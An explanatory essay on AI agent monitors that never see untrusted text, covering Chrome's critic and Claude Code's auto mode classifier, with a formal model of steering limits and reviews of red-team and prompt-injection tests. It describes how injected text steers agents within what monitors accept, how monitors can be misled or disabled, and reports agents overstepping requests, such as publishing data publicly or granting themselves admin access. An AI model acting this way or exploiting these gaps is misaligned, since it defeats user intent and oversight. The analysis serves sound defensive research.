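# Can a monitor that never sees untrusted text catch the plans that text has shaped?

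## What is an input-blind monitor, and why is text hidden from it?

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, that it uses to carry out tasks for a user. Agents make mistakes and outsiders can mislead them, so some companies have added a monitor, a separate component that approves or blocks an action before it runs. An input-blind monitor ("blind monitor" for short) never receives the web pages, emails, files and tool results that the agent reads. It has to decide from the user's request and the action that the agent proposes. Google announced one for its Chrome browser in December 2025, and Anthropic followed in March 2026 with one for Claude Code, its programming agent.

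It may seem odd to withhold evidence from a checker. The reason has to do with how agents take in text.

### How an agent comes to obey a web page

Agents work in a loop. The planner, the model that decides what the agent does next, starts from the user's request and proposes a tool call. A tool call is a structured command that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a web address to open or a file to delete. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the planner's input, and the planner then proposes the next call. After a few rounds, that input is a long document containing the user's request and thousands of words written by strangers. Any part that an outsider may have written is untrusted text. A language model has no built-in barrier that stops it from following instructions in untrusted text as if they came from the user.

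Attackers exploit this through prompt injection. They plant instructions in untrusted text, and the planner follows them as if the user had given them. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) lists malicious sites, frames of third-party content and user reviews among the places where a browser agent can meet such instructions, so a reputable site can carry an attack without its owner's knowledge. The agent may then make a payment or send out private data. Programming agents face the same problem. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can pass a malware check and still load a README, a project's introductory file, that contains malicious instructions into the model's context.

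Developers train their models to resist prompt injection, with considerable success. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a prompt injection benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Persistent attackers can therefore still succeed sometimes, and the damage can be hard to spot afterwards because when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the call appears in the log as successful and authorised.

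Asking the user before each risky step is a less effective safeguard than one would hope. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. A model can check the steps instead, without fatigue, but the designer then has to decide what that model should read.

### Sighted monitors, blind monitors and blind planners

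A sighted monitor reads the untrusted text along with the request and the plan (the action or sequence of actions that the planner proposes, with their arguments). OpenAI built one for Codex, its programming agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* page, this monitor typically gets the user's messages, the agent's updates to the user, the relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the action awaiting approval, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts but rarely does.

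A sighted monitor can use this context to trace where an action came from. If the agent issues a command to upload a file, for example, the monitor can check the transcript and find that the idea came from a web page. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) includes obeying untrusted content that conflicts with the user's instructions among the behaviours the reviewer should stop. A monitor can do this more easily when it can see where an instruction came from.

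But the monitor is a language model too, and its context now contains the passage that misled the planner. An attacker who knows about the monitor can write text to mislead both models. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the system) found cases where the reviewer, a capable model, could be misled into approving commands. They do not say whether tool outputs misled it, so this is only indirect evidence for hiding those outputs from the monitor.

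A blind monitor avoids this danger because it never sees the passage, and a model cannot follow an instruction that never enters its context. But it also loses the evidence the passage would have provided. Whether hiding the passage is worthwhile depends on how often the monitor needs that evidence to tell a good plan from a bad one.

A system can also have a blind planner, which fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, so the text can't change the sequence of actions. With a blind monitor, the planner reads everything and only the monitor is shielded. The two approaches are related, as Parker credits Chrome's monitor partly to the dual-LLM pattern and Google DeepMind's CaMeL, two designs that keep a trusted model away from untrusted text.

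### What Chrome's critic receives

Chrome's planner reads page content to decide on each step, which in Parker's view makes it "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection. After the planner chooses an action, a separate model built with Gemini, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. The critic gets metadata about the proposed action but no "unfiltered untrustworthy web content". If it vetoes the action, it sends feedback to the planner, which tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user. Parker concedes that the critic has less context than the planner, but its job is simpler because it only has to approve or reject each action.

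Parker does not list the metadata's fields. In the post's example, the agent adds a T-shirt to a shopping cart. The metadata for that step could record only a click on a certain element of a certain site, or it could include the button's label or the product's name, both of which the shop wrote. The word "unfiltered" could still allow page text in some processed form. The critic certainly does not see the page as a whole, but Google's public description does not establish whether it sees any of the page's text.

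In Chrome, Google supplements the critic with a classifier that checks every page for prompt injection while the agent is active and can block actions that hostile content has prompted. Unlike the critic, the classifier has to read the untrusted text. The agent also tries to stop and ask the user's permission before it completes a purchase.

The critic's inputs do not seem to have changed since. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a Google post from August, still describes the critic as a model that analyses "only the metadata" of a proposed action.

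### What the Claude Code classifier receives

Claude Code's monitor is part of auto mode, a setting that replaces most permission prompts. Fixed rules first allow actions that seem safe, such as reading and searching files or editing them inside the project folder. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and most other actions go to a model that Anthropic calls the transcript classifier. The classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code removes the tool results, the agent's prose, and the descriptions that accompany its tool calls.

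Tool results are hidden from the classifier because hostile content enters through them. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reads a file telling it to post the project's stored secrets to a web address, and then tries to. The classifier does not need to see the file, because sending secrets to an outside address goes against the user's intent whatever prompted it.

The agent's prose goes for a different reason. An agent that wants its action approved might claim that the user had already agreed to it, or that the thing it is about to delete is its own, and a classifier that read such claims might believe them. (An agent that has absorbed hostile text could also repeat it in its prose, so a monitor that read the prose would be getting some of the hidden text at second hand.)

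An input-blind classifier cannot always tell where the agent got its information. Suppose the agent tries to cancel a computing job called "abc123", a name that the user never mentioned. The classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a query result or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for robustness against injection.

The company chose this combination partly on the basis of tests. A version that also read the prose and the tool results was worse at catching agents that overstep the user's request, possibly because a longer transcript gives the agent's framing more influence on the decision. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested. The classifier therefore needs the user's words and has to trust them.

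The monitor's trust in the user's messages can be misplaced. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code, and the agent sent out the user's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The exercise came before auto mode, but Anthropic's conclusion applies to any monitor that judges by the user's intent. If the user typed the instruction, a classifier has nothing anomalous to catch. Hiding untrusted text from the monitor therefore doesn't protect against hostile text that the user submits as the request.

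Anthropic has changed this design more than Google has changed its critic. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company gave the classifier more context about the environment it protects after outside red-teaming. By November, according to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier's inputs were the user's messages, the tool calls other than read-only lookups, and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for a project. Before running a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code also reports to the classifier whether there is any, and developers can attach their own notes to the result of a call.

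Claude Code still removes tool results from these requests. In an example from Anthropic's configuration guide, the agent runs a command to find out whether a code repository is public. The classifier can read the command but not the answer, so the user may have to state the answer in a message. But the agent and the classifier both read the CLAUDE.md file, which an outsider may have written if the project is someone else's.

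An agent can delegate part of a task to a subagent, a second agent that works on its behalf. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its final report along with its actions, as Anthropic now describes the process. The subagent may have written that report after reading untrusted text, so the classifier may be exposed to the text's influence indirectly. The consequences at this stage are limited because an unfavourable review only adds a warning to the report.

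The other detail, which could matter more, is that in many sessions Anthropic's servers now review the actions, replacing the separate classifier requests that Claude Code used to send. A page of personal notes, *Claude Code Auto Mode*, dates the switch to server-side review by default to 19 September 2026. Anthropic's promise to remove tool results covers only "the classifier requests sent by Claude Code itself", and its documentation does not state what the server's check receives. The closest description is for a sister product, a service for running agents on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, the server there weighs the tool, its input, the agent's earlier calls and the user's intent, and does not infer intent from tool results or web pages. This is a weaker promise than blindness, because a monitor could receive a web page without taking instructions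 from it. The March 2026 design is clearly a blind monitor, but Anthropic has not published enough to show whether the server-side version is one.

### A hotel in Lisbon

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel in Lisbon for under 150 euros a night. The agent reads 40 listings. Sixteen fit the request, and one of those 16 contains hostile text that the hotel's owner has addressed to any AI agent that reads it. After reading all the listings, including this text, the planner proposes a booking call with a hotel's name, the dates and the price. A blind monitor receives the request and the booking call. It has no access to the listings and receives no information about how many there were or which ones fit.

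What the monitor can catch depends on what the hostile text leads the planner to do. If the planner tries to email the user's passport details to a stranger, the monitor can block the call without knowing where the idea came from, because the call has nothing to do with booking a room. But if the text leads the planner to choose this hotel over the other 15, a blind monitor has no grounds to object. The call is for a room in Lisbon at under 150 euros, as the user asked, and an agent that had never read the hostile text might have proposed the same one. A sighted monitor could open the listing and find the planted text, at the risk of being misled by it.

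A monitor's accept set is all the plans it would approve for a given request. Steering happens when untrusted text determines which of those plans the agent carries out.

Whether the text can reach the monitor is therefore a separate question from whether it can steer the plan. Parker addresses the first in writing that the critic "cannot be poisoned directly from the web", a claim limited by the word "directly". Even if the monitor were completely isolated from the text, the text could still steer the plan, because the planner has read it. Anthropic acknowledges that an injection that gets past its earlier defences succeeds if it steers the agent into a call that its classifier judges to be safe and in line with what the user wants. A booking at any of the 16 hotels in Lisbon would pass that test.

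## What does hiding the text guarantee, and what does it leave open?

In the Lisbon example, a blind monitor could stop an email containing the user's passport details but had no grounds to stop the steered booking. A small formal model explains the difference. Google and Anthropic describe their monitors in words rather than mathematics, so the model is new, but it rests on standard results from computer security and statistics.

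### The model

Let q be the user's request and u all the untrusted text that the agent reads while carrying it out. The planner turns both into a plan p, and the monitor turns the request and the plan into a verdict:

p = Plan(q, u)

verdict = Check(q, p)

The monitor is blind in the sense that u does not appear in the second line. The monitor's policy, the rules it uses to judge plans, is part of Check and stays the same whatever the agent reads. The accept set A(q) consists of every plan p that Check(q, p) approves.

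Real agents act one step at a time, and a monitor may consider earlier steps when it judges each new one. Claude Code's classifier, for example, reads the agent's previous tool calls. Untrusted text may have shaped those calls, so it could affect the next verdict. The model still applies if p stands for the whole sequence of actions, and a sequence counts as approved only when the monitor approves each action, given the request and the actions before it.

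A language model may also give different verdicts on the same input. A(q) then has to include every plan with any chance of approval, and a planner that keeps trying may eventually get one approved by chance. Anthropic limits the number of tries in Claude Code, which stops the agent and asks the user after three denials in a row or 20 in total.

### What hostile text cannot do

Only approved plans run, so every plan that runs is in A(q). A(q) does not depend on u, so nobody can enlarge it by writing a web page. For example, if A(q) for a hotel request excludes emailing passport details to a stranger, the hotel's owner cannot add that plan by changing the wording of the listing.

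A sighted monitor offers no such assurance. Its verdict is Check(q, u, p), so the plans it approves can vary with the text.

A fixed accept set also makes a blind monitor easier to test. A tester can find out whether it would approve a particular harmful plan for a given request by submitting the two and checking the verdict. With a sighted monitor, the tester would have to try the same plan and request alongside every text an attacker might write.

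The guarantee is useful only to the extent that the accept set, A(q), is narrow. A monitor that approved everything would also satisfy the guarantee, and A(q) includes any plan the monitor approves by mistake. Anthropic tries to keep the set small by instructing its classifier to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of its examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent finds the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The classifier should block this because the user never identified that job.

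Applied strictly, the same rule would make the monitor block all 16 suitable bookings in the hotel request, because the user did not name a hotel. People delegate tasks like this because they want the agent to choose, and a monitor that allows this must have more than one plan in its accept set.

### The same plan gets the same verdict

If two different texts lead the planner to the same plan, the monitor receives the same inputs and gives the same verdict (or, if its answers vary, has the same probability of approving). The steered booking in Lisbon is therefore just as likely to be approved as an honest booking at the same hotel.

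Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, prove that errors are unavoidable when a decider lacks the information to tell an attack from an honest action. They compare two situations in which the decider has the same information. In one, an action is appropriate, and in the other, an attacker has brought it about and it is inappropriate. The decider must therefore allow the action with the same probability in both. If that probability is 70%, it lets the attack through 70% of the time and blocks the honest action 30% of the time. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

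The theorem is conditional. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian stress that it does not prove that every deployment has such a pair of states, and that further verification can distinguish the states in a pair. But hiding the text creates more pairs, because a blind monitor cannot distinguish two states that differ only in what the listings contain and lead to the same booking, even if a sighted monitor easily could.

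Reading the text does not always help. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The claim reads the same whether it is true or false, so a monitor that sees the email could not verify the approval any better than one that doesn't. Verifying it would require a check with the department head or with a record that the sender cannot forge.

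### Why this falls short of noninterference

Noninterference, a concept from computer security, is a stronger guarantee than hiding the text provides. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines one group of users as noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does, using a given set of commands, affects what the second group sees. The formal test compares what the second group sees after a history of commands with what it sees when the system is run again without the first group's commands. If the two outputs match for every possible history, the first group does not interfere.

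An agent with a blind monitor fails this test. Here the first group is the people who wrote the listings, and the second is the user. If deleting the hostile passage moves the booking from one hotel to another, the passage's author has interfered with what the user gets. Blinding the monitor removes u from Check but not from Plan, so the plan that runs can still depend on u. That dependence can only affect which member of A(q) is chosen, which amounts to four bits for 16 equally acceptable hotels.

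Even the monitor's verdict can depend on text it never sees, because that text can change the plan. A hostile listing might lead the planner to propose the passport email, which the monitor blocks. Without that listing, the planner might have proposed an ordinary booking, which the monitor would approve. Hiding the text from the monitor guarantees only that the text can't affect the verdict in any other way.

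Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, studied guarantees of this weaker form, which let information flow from one part of a system to another only through a named intermediary. Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts messages sent over a network. The body of each message passes through the encryption unit, while the header goes through a bypass, because the network's switches have to read it. The policy forbids information from reaching the network side by any other path. Rushby adds that specifying what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is a separate problem.

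For a blind monitor, the harder problem is whether to trust the planner, which sits between the untrusted text and the monitor. Engineers can trust an encryption unit because it does one fixed job that they can verify. But the planner decides what goes into the plan, and the hostile text may have misled it.

Noninterference began largely as a way to keep secrets from leaking out, but an agent's user also has to worry about bad influence coming in. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), the source of the Biba model, addresses this second problem. It distinguishes direct sabotage, in which an attacker alters something protected, from indirect sabotage, in which a trusted program is harmed by using data an attacker supplied. The report compares direct sabotage to an assault with a knife and indirect sabotage, which prompt injection resembles, to poison in the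 victim's food.

The model's strict policy gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level. A program may read only data at its own level or higher, and may modify only data at its own level or lower, so no chain of reads and writes can carry information from a lower level to a higher one. Under this policy, a planner that reads a stranger's hotel listing would have to run at the lowest level, where it could not modify the user's bank account or make a booking in the user's name.

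A less strict version lets a program read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trusted data it has read. The planner could then start with permission to book but would lose it when it opened the first listing. MITRE called this "rather disagreeable" because a program can, by reading, lose access it needs and can't regain it without a restart.

Strictly applied, the policy would also forbid the blind monitor from reading the plan, because the monitor is supposed to be at a high integrity level and the planner is at a low one. Security researchers use the term "endorsement" for a deliberate exception that lets low-integrity data into a high-integrity place. Each approval by a blind monitor amounts to an endorsement made on the spot.

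Most useful agents need exceptions of this sort. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) points out that an agent paying the amount stated on an invoice violates classical integrity by design, because an attacker may have written the invoice. Nobody can write the endorsements in advance, since the model chooses the agent's behaviour anew for each task. A companion paper, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), calls noninterference "too strong" for agents and proposes comparing them instead with a reference agent that reads untrusted text but never obeys it.

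*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) relaxes noninterference in another way, and its model is the nearest published one to the model here. It defines violations, such as revealing a secret or selecting a forbidden action, and requires that hostile text change the probability of a violation by no more than a small amount, compared with harmless text that carries the same permitted information. A blind monitor can meet this standard perfectly for the plans that run, because if A(q) contains no violating plan, the probability of carrying one out is zero whatever the text contains. But booking one suitable hotel instead of another is not a violation, so a system could meet the standard perfectly even if hostile text determined which suitable hotel it booked every time.

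### How much steering a blind monitor can detect

A monitor might still catch some steering by noticing that a plan is unusual. Statistics sets a limit on how well this can work.

Fix a request q. Let Honest(p) be the probability that the planner proposes p when all the text is honest, and Attack(p) the probability when some of it is hostile. Let block(p) be the probability that the monitor blocks p. The detection rate is the share of plans proposed under attack that the monitor blocks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honestly proposed plans that it blocks. Adding up over all plans gives

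detection rate = Σ block(p) × Attack(p)

false-alarm rate = Σ block(p) × Honest(p)

and therefore

detection rate − false-alarm rate = Σ block(p) × [Attack(p) − Honest(p)].

Since block(p) must lie between 0 and 1, the last sum is largest when the monitor blocks every plan that is more likely under attack than under honest text and approves the rest. The sum then equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of |Attack(p) − Honest(p)| over all plans. No blind monitor can achieve a gap between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate larger than this distance. The distance ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no plan in common.

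This is the standard limit on telling two distributions apart, in different notation. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves that the smallest possible sum of the two error rates is one minus the total variation distance between them. When that distance is 0, the error rates add up to 1, as in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem.

If the distance is 0.3, for example, a monitor that blocks 5% of honest plans can catch at most 35% of attacks. A more capable model may get closer to this limit but cannot exceed it, because the limit is set by the information in the plans, however well the monitor reasons about them. Real monitors may all fall well short of it.

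### The hotels again

Suppose an honest planner is equally likely to book any of the 16 suitable hotels, and hostile text, when present, always makes the planner book the hotel that planted it.

Suppose the monitor could identify the hotel the attack targets. The attack would always book that hotel, while honest planners would book it with probability 1/16, so the distance between the two distributions would be 15/16. By blocking every booking there, the monitor would catch every attack and wrongly block one honest booking in 16.

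Suppose the monitor lacks that knowledge and every hotel is equally likely to be the cheat. Averaged over the 16 possible attacks, each hotel receives 1/16 of the bookings, the same as under honest text. The distance is therefore 0, and the monitor detects attacks no better than chance. Blocking bookings at four randomly chosen hotels would catch a quarter of the attacks, but it would also block a quarter of the honest bookings. The four may include the cheat, but the designer has no way to ensure that.

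Partial knowledge gives results in between. If the monitor had trusted information that the cheat was one of four particular hotels, each would receive a quarter of the bookings under attack and a sixteenth under honest text. The distance would be 4 × (1/4 − 1/16), or 3/4. Blocking all four would catch every attack but also block a quarter of the honest bookings, which few users would accept.

Even if an honest planner given the same 40 listings would pick the best-rated hotel nearly every time, the blind monitor can't tell which choices are suspicious, because it hasn't seen the ratings in the listings. As far as it can tell, any of the 16 hotels could be the best-rated, and averaged over those possibilities, the honest choices are still evenly spread. A sighted monitor can also use the ratings, so its limit is at least as high as the blind monitor's, although it will fall short of that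 limit if the hostile text misleads it.

Now suppose the attacker wants a wire transfer. Say the planner proposes a transfer to a stranger in one of every 10,000 hotel requests when the listings are honest, and every time when they contain the hostile text. The distance is then at least 0.9999. A blind monitor that blocks all such transfers catches every attack and blocks only one in 10,000 honest requests. Reading the listings could widen the gap between those two rates by at most 0.0001, so the monitor loses practically nothing by being blind here.

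How much the monitor misses by not seeing the text therefore depends on what the attacker wants. A thief needs a plan that honest planners rarely propose, but a hotel owner who wants more guests needs only one that they propose all the time. The monitor can't detect the hotel owner's influence by judging that single plan, however carefully it does so.

Several plans together can reveal more than a single plan can. Suppose the same hostile listing steers two users' agents, and a monitor sees both bookings. Two honest planners that chose evenly and independently would agree one time in 16, while two steered planners always agree. A rule that raises an alarm whenever the bookings match would therefore catch every attack, with a false-alarm rate of 1/16. The distance rises from 0 to 15/16, even though the monitor still cannot know beforehand which hotel is cheating. The gain would be smaller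 with real planners, because two honest ones that read the same ratings would often agree as well. Claude Code's classifier could not make this comparison, because it judges each session separately.

### The conditions

The derivation assumes that the hidden text can influence the monitor's inputs and rules only through the plan, and that the monitor checks every action. The second assumption is much older than AI agents. MITRE's 1977 report required a reference monitor, the component that decides which programs may access which data, to check every access, to be safe from tampering, and to be provably correct in enforcing its policy.

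Nobody can yet prove that a language model enforces a policy correctly, but A(q) is still fixed. Gaps in coverage matter more. In Claude Code, hostile text can cause anything in A(q) and anything the fixed rules allow, such as edits to project files, which the user can review later.

Tampering with the policy is a practical concern too. Dongol cites a 2025 vulnerability in which a comment in a source file could make GitHub Copilot's agent switch off its own approval prompts. An agent that can rewrite the policy can choose what the policy accepts, so Anthropic instructs the classifier by default to block changes to the agent's permission settings.

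The plan must not quote the untrusted text. If it does, the verdict still depends only on q and p, and A(q) is still a fixed set, but that set may include plans that the monitor approves only because of persuasive words in them. This condition is hard to meet in programming. When an agent writes a script and then runs it, Anthropic's classifier has to read the script to judge what it does, including anything the agent copied from a stranger's file. Otherwise the agent could hide a dangerous command inside a harmless-looking one. A booking call containing only a date, a price and a hotel number from a fixed list would leave far less room for persuasion.

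The request, q, has to come from someone the user trusts, normally the user. Whoever writes q selects the accept set, so pasting in a stranger's prompt defeats the monitor. The same problem arises less obviously when an agent hands part of a task to a subagent. The agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so whatever the agent asks for looks authorised. If hostile text has already misled the agent, that text has in effect influenced q. Anthropic has the classifier check the instruction when the agent delegates, while the agent's choice can still be distinguished from the user's original request.

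Finally, the monitor must not rely on any memory that untrusted text can influence. Suppose it consults a stored list of websites the user trusts. Its verdict becomes Check(q, p, m), where m is the list. If the agent can add to the list after reading untrusted text, a page it reads on Monday can lead the monitor to accept more plans on Tuesday. To prevent this, the monitor would have to judge each new entry as strictly as the plans the entry will later permit.

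The same goes for unintended inputs, such as how long the planner takes to respond. Covert channels like this are best known for leaking secrets, but they can also be used to influence the system that receives the signals. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) gives the example of a tampered accounting program that picks up hidden signals from a user with a lower integrity level, who can then make it print cheques for money the company does not owe.

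## How well do blind monitors do in tests and in use?

Nearly all the published figures on blind monitors concern Claude Code. Anthropic evaluated its classifier in March 2026 and released more tests in August, some by outside firms. Google has said much less about how well Chrome's critic performs. The tests cover cases where the agent oversteps the user's request in an attempt to help and cases where hostile text has taken over the agent. The evidence about overstepping is better, although hostile text is the main reason for hiding tool results from the monitor.

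### The March 2026 evaluation

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. To measure false alarms, it used 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work. To measure misses, it collected 52 real overeager actions, in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. These came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic also generated 1,000 synthetic attempts, many of them disguised, to send data out, such as by pushing code to an untrusted server or putting a password in a web address.

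The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, works in two stages. First, a fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a one-word verdict. If it blocks the action, the model receives the same input again and reasons before deciding. The second stage lets through harmless actions that the filter blocked, but also some dangerous ones.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Exfiltration attempts missed (of 1,000) |
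|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Users get both stages, so the second row describes the product. On exfiltration, the product's detection rate is about 94 percentage points higher than its false-alarm rate. For any blind monitor, this gap can't exceed the total variation distance between exfiltration attempts and ordinary work, taking requests and plans together, so that distance must be about 0.94 or more. A monitor can therefore recognise most exfiltration attempts of this kind without reading the text that prompted them. However, real attempts may be subtler than Anthropic's synthetic ones.

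The 17% is less certain because it is about nine actions out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier could wrongly treat that as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the existing history. Seeing the tool results would probably not have helped, because the classifier already had both the user's words and the command. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

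The classifier no longer has to judge whether a user has consented to sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Under rules that Anthropic described in August, it should never approve this, even if the user asks for it. A user who wants to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

The March rates are also for single actions, while an agent can try again after a denial. Claude Code stops an agent after three denials, so if each exfiltration attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of approval, an agent that kept trying would get one through about 16% of the time. The real figure depends on how much the agent varies its attempts.

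### Would the tool results have helped?

Anthropic hides tool results from the classifier partly because it thinks the classifier rarely needs them, and partly because the classifier did worse on the overeager actions when it could read both the tool results and the agent's prose.

That test result is limited evidence for blindness. Anthropic gives no figures for the drop, and with only 52 actions, a few changed verdicts could account for it. The company added the prose and the tool results together, so the prose alone may have caused the whole drop, which would fit Anthropic's suggestion that the agent's framing influenced the decision. The test also used overeager actions rather than prompt injections, so it does not show how often hostile tool results would have misled the monitor.

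The best possible sighted monitor is at least as good as the best possible blind one, so this finding doesn't mean that tool results contain nothing useful. Anthropic's comparison shows how one model performed on a longer input in early 2026, and a stronger model might do better.

Anthropic concedes that, because the classifier never sees untrusted text, it cannot always tell where the agent got its information. The March figures do not show how many errors this causes.

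An outside test found much higher error rates. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (November 2026) examined the permission checkers of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. It ran the client-side form of Claude Code's classifier, which did not read tool outputs. The classifier was wrong on 32 of 76 actions, and on more than a third of the actions in each of the two classes it was scored on. These rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, which comes from ordinary traffic. The paper's main finding is that checkers do better when the scope of the user's authorisation is explicit, which fits Anthropic's diagnosis that its classifier tends to misread consent.

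### What changed after Apollo Research's attacks

Some of the classifier's errors came from missing information. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data exfiltration, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, including whether a code repository was public, whether it contained unsaved work, and rules about which data could go where.

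Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. According to Anthropic, the classifier caught about half the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks together, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic had already seen some of the attacks behind the 7% miss rate, which could have made it too low. The held-out results suggest that any such effect was small. If the miss rate on the held-out attacks also started at 12%, halving it and adding 2% of the other 88% gives just under 8%. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were built to find the classifier's weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of its miss rate on real traffic.

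When the agent checks whether a repository is public, the classifier cannot read the result. It became more accurate once it got such facts another way, so withholding tool results had made it less accurate, at least in cases like these. Anthropic could recover part of the lost accuracy without showing the classifier any web pages, because Claude Code can look up such facts itself.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no miss rates, so the figures above are Anthropic's. It does list how much the monitor should see as one of the hard design choices. A monitor with too little context cannot decide well, but adding too much exposes it to prompt injection, costs more, slows it down and may make it less accurate. Apollo also discusses when the monitor should intervene. Blocking a risky change as soon as the agent makes it will stop a lot of harmless work, but waiting until the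 agent runs or publishes the change leaves fewer chances to act.

### Auto mode against human reviewers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with the permission prompts it was replacing. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

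Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Still, Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that real users also approve many of them without careful review. The commands in the study were relatively easy for a blind monitor to catch, because honest agents would seldom propose something so plainly dangerous. The 89% is therefore weak evidence of how auto mode would handle a harmful action that looked routine.

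Users are more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. They may pay more attention to a question about what the agent should do than to one of many requests to run a command.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session caused and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The comparison was observational, and people who turned auto mode on may have been doing different work from people who left it off. Flagged sessions are also not typical.

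The payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, reported that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May had included a denial by the classifier. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", but false alarms alone could produce the same rate. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 such actions has about a 10% chance of at least one denial. Someone would have to read the denials to tell the useful ones from the false alarms.

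Anthropic described three denials from within the company. In one, an agent that had failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, an agent tried to stop processes that were supporting training jobs on hundreds of chips. In the third, an agent that needed read-only access to billing data tried to grant full administrative control. In all three accounts, the agent overstepped on its own initiative, and Anthropic mentioned no hostile text.

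### What zero successes in 720 attempts shows

The August report does include a test with hostile text. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 prompt injection scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times each against several models. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm, such as the theft of sensitive data, financial fraud or credential phishing. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

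The classifier had almost nothing to catch. In the same report, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, with permission checks switched off and no additional safeguards. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts.

If auto mode had no effect, a success rate of 0.09% would produce, on average, fewer than one successful attack per model in 720 attempts. All three models would still record zero about one time in seven, assuming the attempts were independent. Repeated runs of one scenario are probably not independent, so the zeros are even less informative. The test does show that these models were very hard to hijack with attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

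A more vulnerable planner tests the safeguards better. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a browser test with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. The September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeats the test with 110 scenarios. Both tests ran in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The table shows how often attacks succeeded. For the two browser tests, it uses the results with extended reasoning turned on.

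| Test | Model | No safeguards | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | 0.09% (average) | 0% |
| Browser, July | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Browser, July | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Browser, July | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Browser, September | Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
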